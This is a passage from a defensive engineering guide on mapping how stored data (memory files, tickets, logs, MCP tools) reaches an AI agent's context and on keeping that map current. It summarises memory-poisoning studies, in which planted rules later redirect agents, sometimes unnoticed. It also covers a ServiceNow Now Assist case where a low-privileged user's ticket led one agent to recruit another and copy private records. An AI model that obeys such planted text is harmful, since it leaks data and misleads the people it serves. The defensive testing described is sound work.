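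Black Widow found 25 vulnerabilities in ten web applications, six of them previously unknown, and reported no false positives. In 13 of the 25, the injected text appeared somewhere other than where the scanner had entered it, so the scanner had to track the strings to find them.

One of the 25 flaws shows why the developer needs to check that each write succeeded. On WackoPicko, a deliberately vulnerable practice site, users must preview a comment and then approve it. If they visit another page first, the comment is lost. Black Widow was the only scanner in the comparison to find the flaw behind this form. An agent that asks for confirmation before saving a memory can lose a planted marker in the same way.

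*Spider-Scents* (Olsson, Eriksson and colleagues, 2024) writes test strings directly into the database instead of submitting them through input forms. On 12 web applications, the scanner changed 79% to 100% of the database columns, while three scanners that used the forms averaged 2% to 60%. It led the researchers to 85 stored XSS vulnerabilities, compared with 32 for the other three scanners combined.

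Writing a marker directly to the database tests whether stored data gets read, but not whether a user could have put it there. Some of the scanner's 133 reports involved values that no user could change, such as a fixed list of US states. For a context map, direct writing works best as a fallback when a marker can't get in through the normal input. It shows the developer whether the store feeds the context, but leaves the "who can write" column unconfirmed.

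### Choosing the markers

A random string is the best marker wherever software copies text without rewriting it. There are about 209 billion strings of eight lowercase letters, so an accidental match is very unlikely. Eriksson and colleagues chose lowercase letters because input checks rarely reject them.

Exact strings can also survive some processing. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) tested whether planted codes could identify which agent had visited a server or taken part in a conversation. When nothing filtered the agent's input, a text search recovered every planted code. In a separate test of software that prepares web pages for a model, ordinary page cleaning left nearly all the markers intact. Fewer survived when a language model extracted the page's content first, but each type of visible marker did so more than 60% of the time.

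The researchers also tested a filter that removes anything resembling a tracking identifier. If an agent's software includes such a filter, a marker that looks like a word will probably get past it more often than a long code with digits and dashes.

On path P6, the agent summarises the ticket and may well drop a random string, so the developer can add a distinctive fact. The test ticket might say that the customer's billing contact is Ottoline Quennet, who wants invoices on the 19th of each month. A summary could shorten this to "invoice O. Quennet on the 19th", and a search for the surname would still find it. If the ticket contains both the fact and a random string, and only the fact appears in the memory file, the developer also learns that a model rewrote the text before it reached the file.

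The planted fact should contain an invented name or an unusual number, because an ordinary fact, such as a request for a refund, could have come from many tickets. A language model can look for looser paraphrases, but it may mistake similar text for a copy, as NeuroTaint did.

A random string on its own has almost no meaning, so vector search won't retrieve it for an ordinary question. To test P3, the developer should put the marker inside a help article that answers a likely question. If the index splits articles into passages, each passage needs its own marker. Otherwise, a search could return an unmarked passage without the developer detecting it.

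Every field should also have its own marker. In Olsson and colleagues' comparison, the scanner ZAP used the same number, 5397, in all its test scripts. It stored one script in a hospital management program and kept encountering it later, so it reported 26 vulnerabilities where there was one. Eriksson and colleagues found that the scanner Arachni also reused its test strings. It reported 31 vulnerabilities in a program called SCARF, but they counted three after removing false reports and duplicates.

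Short markers fit in more fields. The test string in *Spider-Scents* was at least 30 characters long, too long for a username column that held 25. For a field that accepts only numbers, the developer can use an unusual valid value, such as a price of 4,817.93, though it is more likely to match other data by accident.

Some stored data leaves no searchable trace. If a tool returns only the number of open tickets, a marker planted in a ticket won't appear in the result. The developer can instead compare two runs, as ARDILLA does, by calling the tool before and after adding a ticket and checking whether the result changes. A text search also can't find words inside a picture, but the developer can check whether the logged call includes the image file.

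### A marker in a log line

Origin labels can't show who wrote the text that arrives on P4, but markers sometimes can.

Suppose the test application sends its logs to the vendor. The developer visits the application's website with one marker in the field that identifies the browser, then types another marker as the username in a failed login. The developer also triggers a database error whose message contains a third marker. In a new session, the developer uses a staff member's test account to ask the agent why some customers had trouble signing in that morning. The agent calls the vendor's tool, and the developer searches the logged context for the three markers.

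The request must not mention the markers. If the staff member asked the agent to search the logs for `qhwzmkte`, the string would enter the context with the request, and its presence there would prove nothing about the server. To test whether the vendor's server saves search queries and returns them later, however, the developer has the agent search for a fourth marker in one session and looks for it in sessions a week later.

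The results might look like this:

| Where the developer put the marker | Seen in a later context? | Entry in the map |
|---|---|---|
| Browser field of a web request | Yes | Any visitor to the website can write to P4 |
| Username in a failed login | Yes | Anyone who can open the login page can write to P4 |
| Database error message | No, in 20 sessions | Unconfirmed |
| The agent's own search query | Yes, a week later | The server stores queries and returns them |

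The developer now knows that P4 carries text written by strangers. The markers can't reveal stores the developer never wrote to, such as another customer's logs on the same server. Because the server belongs to someone else, the developer should use only their own account and get the vendor's permission for anything beyond normal use.

### How often stored text returns

Xie and colleagues ran a similar test using hostile text instead of harmless markers. They built 486 cases, set in online shopping, travel and finance, around an agent with a memory, a file workspace and 14 tools. They ran each case three times on each of five models.

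Every run began with a fresh, isolated copy of the system. The agent received the hostile request and might save something from it. The researchers then ended the session, discarded the conversation and kept the stored state. A new session began with an innocent request from another user. The researchers detected writes by comparing the stored state before and after. They used records of where each part of the context came from to detect incorporation, the return of stored text to the context. They judged activation by whether the agent's answer or actions matched the attacker's aim.

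The average rates, applied to 1,000 attempts, work out as follows:

| Stage | Average rate | Remaining from 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stores the text | 77.4% | 774 |
| The text enters a later context | 86.3% of stored cases | 668 |
| The text changes the agent's behaviour as intended | 64.6% of incorporated cases | 432 |

The reported end-to-end rate was slightly lower, at 41.9%, because the researchers averaged it separately across models and settings.

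Stored text always entered the context when the software loaded it unconditionally, but only about half the time when loading was conditional. In 79.4% of the cases where stored text failed to return, the agent had not invoked retrieval. A marker is therefore often missing because of the task chosen for the test, so the developer should try a different task before concluding that there is no path into the context.

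Harmless markers will probably get into stores more than 77.4% of the time, because 71.3% of the failed writes were refusals and a model has little reason to refuse to store an invoice date.

### Why the agent's behaviour is a poor guide

In Xie and colleagues' experiment, a developer who watched only what the agent did, without checking the context log, would have missed 35.4% of the cases in which stored text entered the context.

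How often the agent acted on stored text that entered its context varied widely with the model. In the shopping cases, GLM-5.1 did so every time, so watching its behaviour would have revealed every incorporation. In the travel cases, Llama-3.1-8B did so only 12.6% of the time, so watching its behaviour would have missed about seven in eight. Results also varied with the type of text. Measured from start to finish, attacks that planted a false fact succeeded 73.6% of the time, while attacks that tried to change the agent's preferences succeeded 6.8% of the time.

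A harmless marker would probably be even harder to detect this way because, unlike the hostile texts, it isn't designed to change what the agent does.

Even when stored text affects an agent, an observer may not notice. *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and Claude Code with two models each, running 288 cases three times on each pairing, for a total of 3,456 runs. In the first session, the agent encountered an unauthorised rule, usually in outside material such as an imported note. The researchers checked whether the rule had entered the agent's memory, removed the original material and started a new session with a legitimate task. In one example, a note changed which company the agent later named as the recipient of an expense payment.

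When a rule from outside material had entered memory, the agents followed it 59.38% to 76.39% of the time, depending on the agent and model. In 55.71% of these cases on average, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and did nothing that the evaluating model judged abnormal. Someone reading the finished expense summary would notice a problem only if they knew the correct recipient.

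These figures don't measure how often ordinary text would return, because the first session explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention, and the agent got a follow-up request if it hadn't saved the rule. The published rates also don't separate rules that never entered the later context from rules that entered it and had no effect, though a log of the context would.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues put the rule in an image on a web page or in matching text. In each version, the agent followed the rule six times even though the memory check had found no sign of it. They suggest that the check missed something or that the rule reached the later session through another channel. This is a good reason to search the whole context for markers, including parts that supposedly don't involve memory.

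In *MemHarmBench*, agents were more likely to save a rule when its subject was relevant to the task, by 30 percentage points for OpenClaw and 25 for Claude Code. A billing contact planted in a ticket about invoices is therefore a better marker than a stray remark about the weather.

A developer should look for markers at several intervals, because an agent's use of stored text can change over time. The researchers tested Claude Code immediately after the first session, after two unrelated sessions and after four. Among the runs that had saved the rule at the start, the share that followed it fell from 70% to 60% with GPT-5 and from 62.5% to 50% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. After four unrelated sessions, nine runs with each model had stopped following the rule and three had started. The intervals should also leave time for scheduled jobs such as OpenClaw's "dreaming" to move text between stores.

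### Choosing tasks and counting runs

An unconditional path will show up in almost any session if any conditions on loading are met. A conditional path needs a task that makes the agent fetch the data, and the agent may not fetch it even when directly told to. In *ChainFuzzer*, Wu and colleagues had a language model write a request for each of 200 tool chains, telling the agent which tools to use and in what order. The agents completed the intended chain in only 27.05% of runs.

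The researchers then used the record of each failed run to repair the request. Some requests referred to a file that didn't exist yet, and others led the agent to pass the wrong value to a tool, stop for the user's approval or choose a different tool. After the repairs, the agents completed the intended chain in 95.45% of runs.

The same approach can test a path that static analysis has predicted. If the marker doesn't appear, the developer reads the log to see where the agent left the predicted path, then changes the request. But a path that appears only after careful changes to the request may be rare in normal use, so the map should note which requests revealed it. Running ordinary tasks, such as a sample of last month's requests with the private details removed, gives a better idea of how often the path occurs.

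The number of runs depends on how often the path loads. If a marker appears in a share *p* of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For this chance to be at least 95%, *n* must satisfy:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

| How often the path loads | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|
| Every run | 1 |
| 50% of runs | 5 |
| 10% of runs | 29 |
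| 5% of runs | 59 |
| 1% of runs | 299 |

For rare paths, the number of runs needed is close to 3 divided by *p*. Five runs are enough for a path that loads half the time, like the average conditional path in Xie and colleagues' tests, but a path that loads once in 100 runs needs 299. The developer doesn't need 299 runs for each store, because every run can test all the markers at once.

The calculation works only if the tasks vary as they would in real use. If a path loads only when a customer asks about a failed payment, running a question about delivery times 299 times will never reveal it. Adding new tasks tests more of the agent than repeating one task, which measures how much the model's choices vary on that task.

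### Planting and reading with different accounts

The account that writes a marker should often differ from the one that runs the agent. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello found out why when he tested Now Assist, the set of AI agents in ServiceNow's workplace software. He created a user who could submit tickets but couldn't read other people's, and used that account to write hostile instructions in a ticket's description. Later, an administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket.

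The categorising agent read the description and recruited another agent that could read and change records. This second agent copied text into the low-privileged user's ticket from another ticket that the user couldn't open. It could do this because Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout.

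Default settings let the agents find each other. When a company makes several agents available through the same chat channel, Now Assist puts them on one team and marks each as discoverable. ServiceNow told AppOmni that this behaviour was intended and updated its documentation. The Hacker News reported in November 2025 that Costello also called it "expected behavior". A developer therefore can't count on a patch to remove such a path and should keep it in the map as long as the settings allow it.

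If the developer had tested Now Assist using only the administrator's account, a marker in the ticket would have shown that ticket text reaches the categorising agent, but not that a user with few permissions could supply that text. A fuller test would plant one marker as the low-privileged user and another in a ticket that only the administrator can read. The developer would then run the agents as the administrator and search the separate context of every agent on the team. Finding both markers in one context would show that text from a low-privileged user can appear alongside private data.

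Harmless markers wouldn't have reproduced the whole attack, because they contain no instruction to recruit another agent. To see what text passes between agents, the developer needs an ordinary task that requires two of them, such as categorising a ticket and then updating a related record.

### Removing the markers

Before deleting anything, the developer should search every store for every marker. A marker planted in the ticket table may also turn up in a search index, a log of tool calls or a backup. The developer should add each unexpected copy to the inventory, since the agent may be able to read that copy.

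The safest way to clean up stores under the developer's control is to restore a snapshot taken before the test. Deleting markers one at a time is riskier, especially from settings and instruction files. Olsson and colleagues' scanner regularly undid its changes and checked that the website still worked, because a test string in the wrong place, such as the setting for the site's address, could break every link.

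The developer may be unable to delete a marker from a vendor's server. Keeping the register and never reusing a string lets the developer tell when and where `qhwzmkte` was planted if it appears in a context six months later.

A few more sessions are worth running after the clean-up. If a deleted marker still appears in the context, the agent is reading a copy that the search missed, and the block where the marker appears shows where to look for that copy.

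## Judging how complete the map is and keeping it current

Analysing the code, logging real sessions and planting markers each give a developer a partial map of the agent. The table compares these methods using the support agent's six paths. "Static analysis" here covers all the code analysis: matching writes to reads, tracing tools and prompts, and building a graph of the agent program.

| | Static analysis | Run-time tracking | Probing with markers |
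|---|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Source code for the tools and the agent program | Control of the code that assembles the context, and labels that last between sessions | A test copy of the agent, a way to write to each store, and the full text of every call |
| What it can't see | Closed tools, tools attached while the program runs, the model's choices | Paths that no recorded session used, stores behind closed tools | Stores that nobody marked, text that a model rewrote beyond recognition |
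| How its errors show | False paths look like real ones until someone checks them, and missed paths leave no sign | Unused paths look absent, and merged labels credit one block to too many stores | A missing marker can mean that there is no path or that the task was wrong, but false matches are very rare |
| Main cost | Setting up several analysers and reviewing their reports | Changing the agent's software, then storing and protecting the logs | Running enough varied sessions, such as 299 for a path that loads in 1% of them |
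| P1, P2 and P5: memory file, ticket text, display name | Found | Found once a session uses them | Found once a session uses them |
| P3: help articles | Found for the whole index | Found for the articles that searches returned | Found for the marked passages that searches returned |
| P4: application logs | Server found, stores unknown | Server found, stores unknown | Found for each kind of log entry that carried a marker |
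| P6: summarised ticket | Possible path | Found if the label survives the summary and the change of session | Found if the summary keeps the planted fact |

The best evidence for a path depends on the path. Markers reveal the most about P4, and static analysis reveals the most about P3.

It makes sense to merge the three lists and record the evidence for each path. A path is "observed" if it appeared in a log or a marker test, and "predicted" if only the code suggests it. A predicted path that never appears may not exist, or may just be rare. The developer should delete it only after finding a reason it can't occur, such as that it depends on a feature nobody can switch on.

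### Why nobody can certify every path

The merged map's recall is still unknown. Published recall figures, such as 30 out of 32 for Hou and colleagues' analyser, don't establish it because they come from cases that someone had already discovered.

Closed servers are the most obvious obstacle to judging whether the map is complete. Testing can show that a vendor's server returns data from a store, but it can't prove that the server never will. The server might include billing records only on the last day of the month, or the vendor might connect a new database tomorrow.

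Gaps also appear where the code is public. SCAN-MCP, the analyser that looks for dangerous chains of tools on one server, couldn't connect 9,654 of the 90,200 tools it discovered (10.7%) to the code that implements them, so it left them out of the rest of the analysis. When Zha and colleagues checked 100 of the servers by hand, they found relevant code for all 754 tools, so a person could probably fill many of these gaps. But an excluded tool produces no reports, which a developer who looks only at the reports could mistake for a clean result.

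A static analysis also describes only the tools that existed when it ran. A program can attach more tools during a session, and a server can change its tool list between sessions. Even *AgentFlow*, which allows for any sequence of calls the model might choose, covers only the tools and links it has recognised.

The number of combinations grows quickly too. Ordered pairs increase roughly with the square of the number of tools, and longer chains multiply faster:

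| Tools | Ordered pairs | Ordered chains of three | Ordered chains of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 720 | 5,040 |
| 22 | 462 | 9,240 | 175,560 |
| 50 | 2,450 | 117,600 | 5,527,200 |

In Zha and colleagues' test on a server with 22 tools, a language model judged each pair in 0.44 seconds for about $0.0004. At that rate, 2,450 pairs would take 18 minutes and cost about a dollar. A person who spent five minutes checking each answer would need about 204 hours.

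SCAN-MCP judged that 79% of the pairs it checked on the 100 servers weren't real links. If the real links were spread evenly, about 52,000 of the 5.5 million four-tool chains would remain, which is still far too many to test by hand.

If an agent had 50 tools, ten from each of five servers, 2,000 of the 2,450 pairs would cross from one server to another, and SCAN-MCP would examine none of them. Zhao and colleagues argue that defenders have to consider these combinations as well as the individual servers.

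Filters that make a list manageable also remove real results. When Zha and colleagues ran SCAN-MCP without its checks on evidence and code patterns, it produced 519 reports instead of 150. They confirmed 168 of the 519, and the full system had kept 124 of those (73.8%). Finding the other 44 meant reviewing 369 more reports, about eight for each one confirmed. A developer building a map might accept that extra work only for stores that strangers can write to.

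The 73.8% isn't SCAN-MCP's recall, because both versions could have missed the same flaws. Zha and colleagues say that listing every source, sink, link and exploitable chain in real repositories is "not feasible", and they measured only precision for these steps.

A developer can still rule out some paths. If the agent's database account has no permission to read the billing table, no query made through that account can return the table's contents, regardless of what the model does or how many tools share the account. Removing access is therefore often a better use of time than searching for evidence that the agent never uses it. But removing access to the table doesn't restrict copies of the data elsewhere, such as in a log or a spreadsheet.

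### Estimating the total from the overlap of two searches

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, tagging them, putting them back, and counting the tags in a later catch. Suppose they tag 100 fish and then catch 50, of which 10 have tags. Tagged fish make up a fifth of the later catch, so the 100 tagged fish are probably about a fifth of the lake's population, which gives an estimate of 500.

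This method is called capture-recapture. In its simplest form, the estimate is:

*N̂* = *n*₁*n*₂ / *m*

*N̂* is the estimated total, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of items that the two searches found, and *m* is the number that both found. With small numbers, statisticians often prefer Chapman's version, which has less bias:

*N̂* = (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1) / (*m* + 1) − 1

Software engineers have borrowed the method to estimate how many defects remain after a review. According to *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), Eick and colleagues introduced this use by treating the defects each inspector found as a catch. They tried it on 13 reviews of software requirements and designs but couldn't check their estimates because nobody knew the true number of defects.

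The estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The total stays the same during both searches.
- If one search finds an item, the other is neither more nor less likely to find it.
- All items are equally easy to find.
- Every reported item is real, and the person comparing the lists can tell when both contain the same item.

Software often breaks these assumptions. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) notes that an estimate of the flaws in one version of a program may have little value if programmers are changing the code quickly. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) rejects applying the method to fuzzing, which means feeding a program large numbers of unusual inputs to make it crash. The crashes aren't statistically independent, and it is often unclear whether two of them have the same cause.

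### What the overlaps in the SCAN-MCP study imply

Zha and colleagues published the overlaps needed to estimate a total for their sample, but didn't make the estimate themselves. On 100 servers, they confirmed 105 of SCAN-MCP's reports about single tools. Three other analysers they ran also produced confirmed findings: the rule-based scanner Semgrep; A.I.G, Tencent's language-model scanner; and "Pure-LLM", which gave the raw code to the model SCAN-MCP uses for reasoning.

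Setting *n*₁ to 105 gives these results:

| Other analyser | Its confirmed findings (*n*₂) | Shared with SCAN-MCP (*m*) | Simple estimate | Chapman estimate, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep | 27 | 22 | 129 | 128 (109 to 147) |
| A.I.G | 70 | 27 | 272 | 268 (202 to 333) |
| Pure-LLM | 58 | 14 | 435 | 416 (252 to 579) |

These totals show how unreliable the method can be. Depending on the comparison, SCAN-MCP found 81%, 39% or 24% of the single-tool vulnerabilities in the same 100 servers. The totals count vulnerabilities, not context paths, so they don't show how many stores feed an agent.

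The Semgrep estimate is too low. Pure-LLM found 44 confirmed vulnerabilities that SCAN-MCP missed, and adding them to SCAN-MCP's 105 gives 149 distinct ones. That is more than the estimated total of 129 and just above the top of the 95% range, which accounts for chance but not for broken assumptions.

Dependence between the methods probably explains much of the spread. If two analysers find the same easy cases, their overlap is large and the estimate comes out too low. This may have happened with Semgrep and SCAN-MCP. Both use patterns to look for known dangerous operations, so both would easily find an obvious system command.

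If two analysers specialise in different cases, their overlap is small and the estimate comes out too high. The test without filters showed that SCAN-MCP's filters remove 36 real single-tool findings. Pure-LLM has no such filters, so it may have found many cases that SCAN-MCP discards. Their overlap was the smallest of the three even though they share a reasoning model, so a developer can't tell from how similar two methods look whether the estimate is too high or too low.

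Poor matching also pushes the estimate up. Biologists who identify animals from genetic samples sometimes misread a sample and record an animal that doesn't exist. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* calls such animals "ghost" individuals, which increase the count but never the overlap. The same thing happens in a software comparison if two analysers describe one flaw differently and a reviewer counts it twice.

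### Paths that every method misses

Capture-recapture can't count items that are invisible to both searches. Suppose an agent has 200 context paths, and half of them are hidden behind closed tools. Two static analysers each find 80 of the 100 visible paths, and 64 appear on both lists. The formula gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, which is the correct number of visible paths but omits the 100 hidden ones.

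Adding tools doesn't always help. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) compared scanners on 194 known passwords and other credentials exposed by web applications. Twenty-seven of them (13.9%) were missed by every scanner and found only by a manual search.

For a context map, a developer would do best to compare two methods that are as different as possible, such as static analysis and markers. Suppose static analysis finds 20 real paths, markers find 15, and 12 are on both lists. The developer has 23 distinct paths, and the formula gives an estimated total of 25. But both methods usually start from the same inventory. If the developer forgot that the agent can read an old mailbox, the mailbox has no marker and the static analysis may not include it as a source. The estimate of 25 then leaves out the mailbox and anything else missing from the inventory.

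A small gap between the number of paths found and the estimated total is weak evidence that the map is complete. A large gap is more useful because it suggests that further searching would find more paths.

Another approach measures recall directly. *Vulnerability Forecasting* describes adding vulnerabilities to a program to see how many the testers find. For a context map, a colleague could add ten artificial paths to the test copy without telling the developer where they are. One might hide a database read inside a wrapper, and another might pass text through two summaries. If the developer's methods find eight, the measured recall is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 49% to 94%. The result applies only to paths like the ones the colleague thought of, but it shows which of those kinds the methods miss.

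### An order of work

The developer can't do everything at once, and some steps need time to produce results. This order starts the slow ones early:

1. List the stores, beginning with everything that the agent's accounts can open.
2. Start logging the origin of each block of context. The log will collect evidence while the other work continues.
3. Match writes to reads, then trace the results into prompts and tool return values.
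4. Build the graph of the agent program and look for tools that share a store, including tools on different servers.
5. Plant markers. Begin with the stores that strangers can write to and with closed tools, where the other methods reveal least.
6. Merge the results, check the disagreements and add artificial paths to estimate recall.

If there is time for only part of this, the inventory and the log are the best place to start. The log covers every part of the context, whatever language or framework the tools use, and the later checks for changes depend on it.

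Each entry in the map needs a date and the versions of the software it describes. Saving a hash of every tool's name, description and input format also helps the developer detect changes later.

### How quickly tools change

A map can become outdated even if the developer's own code doesn't change. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry, a directory where agent programs can find servers. Of the 8,900 with more than one published version, 51.1% had changed their advertised description, software packages or web addresses. In 40.6%, at least one change was "silent", meaning that the description or destination changed while the identifiers stayed the same. In 4.2%, the registry entry kept its name but pointed to a different host. For a remote server, this can mean that another company's computer now supplies the text that enters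 the context.

The registry's records aren't enough to monitor tools. None of the 72,606 version records that Kraishan collected contained tool definitions, because the registry's format has no place for them.

*Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) followed the same registry for 89 days and found slower change. Only 11.9% of entries changed within 30 days, and about three quarters of the servers with enough observations never changed. The two results are compatible because Kraishan's percentages cover only servers with several versions and include changes over up to a year, while Bharti included servers that had never published an update.

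Even at the slower rate of 11.9% a month, an agent with ten servers that changed independently would have about a 72% chance of at least one registry entry changing within a month. Not all of those changes would affect a context path.

Tools themselves change a good deal. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that between early and recent versions of MCP servers, developers modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%. *SchemaCaps* (2026) found 580 changes in releases of 39 MCP packages that still accepted every earlier call. Judging by the wording of the arguments, 14.5% of these changes could still extend what an agent can do with the tool. They came from only six servers, so the figure doesn't show how common such changes are elsewhere.

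### Tool-list changes in the Model Context Protocol

The protocol lets a server notify an agent program when the server's list of tools changes. Under the July 2026 version, the client requests these notices by sending a `subscriptions/listen` request with `toolsListChanged` set to true, according to Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026). The server must not send any type of notice the client hasn't requested. Its reply lists the types it has agreed to send and omits any it doesn't support, so the client should check the reply.

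A subscription also ends when the connection does. For servers that run on the same machine and communicate through standard input and output, the client must subscribe again after reconnecting.

Even a subscribed client may not receive a notice when a server's tool list changes. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) recommends ("SHOULD") but does not require that a server advertising these notices send one, and a server may choose not to offer them at all. As an alternative, each tool list now carries a time to live, the number of milliseconds for which a client may treat the list as fresh. *Caching* (Model Context Protocol, 2026) describes this as a hint, because the server may change its tools before the time runs out. If fetching a new list fails, the client may keep using the old one.

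Some agent programs have ignored the notices. A user of the coding agent Cursor reported on its forum that Cursor's command-line program didn't load a newly added tool until the session restarted, and that Claude Code behaved the same way (*MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*). These reports refer to an earlier version of the protocol, and newer releases of either program may behave differently.

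The notices cover changes to the list of tools, not changes to what the tools do. Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, part of the documentation for the official TypeScript library, explains that the library sends a notice when a server's developer uses it to add, disable or update a tool. If the developer connects an existing tool to a different database without changing the tool's description, the list stays the same, so nothing should trigger a notice.

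Comparing tool lists regularly is therefore safer than waiting for notices. At the start of each session, the developer can fetch every server's tool list, hash each entry and compare the hashes with the saved ones. The July version makes this easier because tool lists no longer vary between connections and servers should return tools in a consistent order, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026). Lists can still vary by user, so the check has to use the agent's own account. If a list has several pages, the developer should fetch all of them from the beginning, because a change between pages can create gaps or duplicates.

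The code that computes the new hashes must prepare the text exactly as the code that saved the old ones did. Bharti once compared hashes of raw descriptions with hashes of descriptions stripped of surrounding spaces, which produced 34 false alarms among 781 entries.

Rechecking only the servers that change often can miss most of the servers whose descriptions change next. In Bharti's test on the registry, rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes caught about 20% of the previously seen servers whose descriptions changed in the next period. Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as its hash changes, along with regular checks of the whole catalogue. The study covered short registry descriptions, not the tool descriptions that a model receives, but a developer with a dozen servers can easily check all of them anyway.

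### Changes that the tool list doesn't show

Matching hashes don't prove that a tool behaves as it did before. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) found that the same call can have different effects in different releases of a server, even when the tool descriptions match. One example was a server for Git, in its releases from November and December 2025.

Version numbers can also fail to show that a tool's output has changed. *ProbeID* (2026) describes an experiment that repeated the same tool calls on 16 servers over 77 days. From day 22 onwards, the outputs of the same seven tools differed from the original recordings, although no server's recorded version had changed.

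For an opaque tool, repeated calls may be the only way to detect such a change. The developer can save a few harmless calls with their results and repeat the calls every week. Exact comparison works for a tool that looks up a fixed record, but logs from the vendor's server on P4 should differ each week, so the developer can compare the kinds of entries and fields that come back instead. A new field called `customer_email` would need its own entry in the map. Repeating the marker tests would also show whether new kinds of text have started to get through.

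### Events that require remapping

Most events affect only part of the map:

| Event | What to do |
|---|---|
| New tool | Find the stores it reads and writes, trace its return value, and compare it with every existing tool in both directions |
| Changed tool description or input format | Read the old and new text side by side, and check whether the tool can now fetch more data |
| New connector | List every store behind it and who can write to each one, then plant markers in them |
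| New version of a server or the agent program | Rerun the static analysis and repeat the marker tests that involve it |
| Remote server moved to a different host | Disconnect it until someone has confirmed the move, then treat it as a new server |
| New model | Repeat the marker tests for conditional paths |
| Changed permissions | Check what the agent can now read and who can now write |

Adding a new tool to the map takes much less time and money than remapping everything. If an agent has 50 tools, a new one creates 100 ordered pairs, because it can come before or after each of the others. A language model could judge those pairs in under a minute for about four cents, at the rate Zha and colleagues measured.

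A changed tool description needs attention even if the code is the same, because whoever edited it has changed the model's input. The new wording may also lead the model to call the tool in new situations, which can make a rare path common.

### Comparing the log with the map

Some changes won't trigger any of these events. A colleague might start copying customer emails into the help articles, for example, without touching the agent. The developer can catch part of this by regularly comparing the logged blocks of context with the map:

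```python
# Each entry in context_map is a pair: (origin, route into the context)
seen = set()

for call in context_log:
    for block in call.blocks:
        for origin in block.origins or ["unknown"]:
            path = (origin, block.route)
            seen.add(path)
            if path not in context_map:
                report("unmapped", path, call.session)

for path in context_map - seen:
    report("not seen in this log", path)
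```

The origin is a store, such as "tickets", and the route is the place where the block entered, such as "result of `open_ticket`" or "memory file". Text that doesn't come from a store, such as the staff member's request, has its own origin, such as "current request", and its own entry in the map so that the check doesn't report it every time.

Suppose a colleague gives the support agent the `save_note` and `read_notes` tools from the earlier example. A week later, the log contains a block with the origin "tickets" and the route "result of `read_notes`". The map doesn't include this pair of origin and route, so the program reports it and the developer can add the path.

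An unmapped pair may be a new path, an old path that the map missed, or a known path whose label changed because someone renamed a table. A block marked "unknown" often means the software lost a label, perhaps when the agent summarised something. The developer should repair the label before trusting the rest of that session's log.

The last two lines of the program list paths that didn't appear in the log. A path for failed payments may go unused for months, so a path's absence from the log isn't a reason to delete it. But if a path that used to appear every day suddenly disappears, the software may have started loading the data by another route.

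The comparison is only as detailed as the labels. Email text copied into a help article would carry the label "help articles" unless the software that copied it kept the original label. Results from the vendor's server have the same problem. Both cases still require the weekly calls and repeated marker tests.

### A safe default for unmapped blocks

A nightly comparison finds an unmapped block after the model has received it. Running the same check just before each model call can find the block in time to keep it out, but the software then needs a rule for handling blocks that aren't in the map.

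To be safe, the software should assume both that a stranger wrote the block and that it contains somebody's private data. If the software treated the block as hostile but not private, the agent might still send the contents to the wrong customer.

The strictest rule is to leave the block out of the context until someone has reviewed it. The software should replace it with a short notice that something is missing, so that the model is less likely to invent the contents. For a new or changed tool, the software can also withhold the tool's description so that the model isn't offered the tool.

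Withholding unmapped data will make some tasks fail. A less strict rule lets an unmapped block in but restricts the rest of the session. The agent then needs a person's approval to send data outside the company, delete anything or spend money. It also can't write to memory, because a summary of the block could then load in every later session. The restrictions have to last until the session ends, because the block may influence everything the model writes after receiving it.

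During the first few weeks, an incomplete map would cause constant interruptions, and staff might get used to approving everything. The developer can start by recording unmapped blocks without enforcing the rule for stores that employees control, while enforcing it from the start for email, web pages, public forms and closed servers. Once reports of unmapped blocks become rare, the developer can enforce the rule for the employee-controlled stores too.
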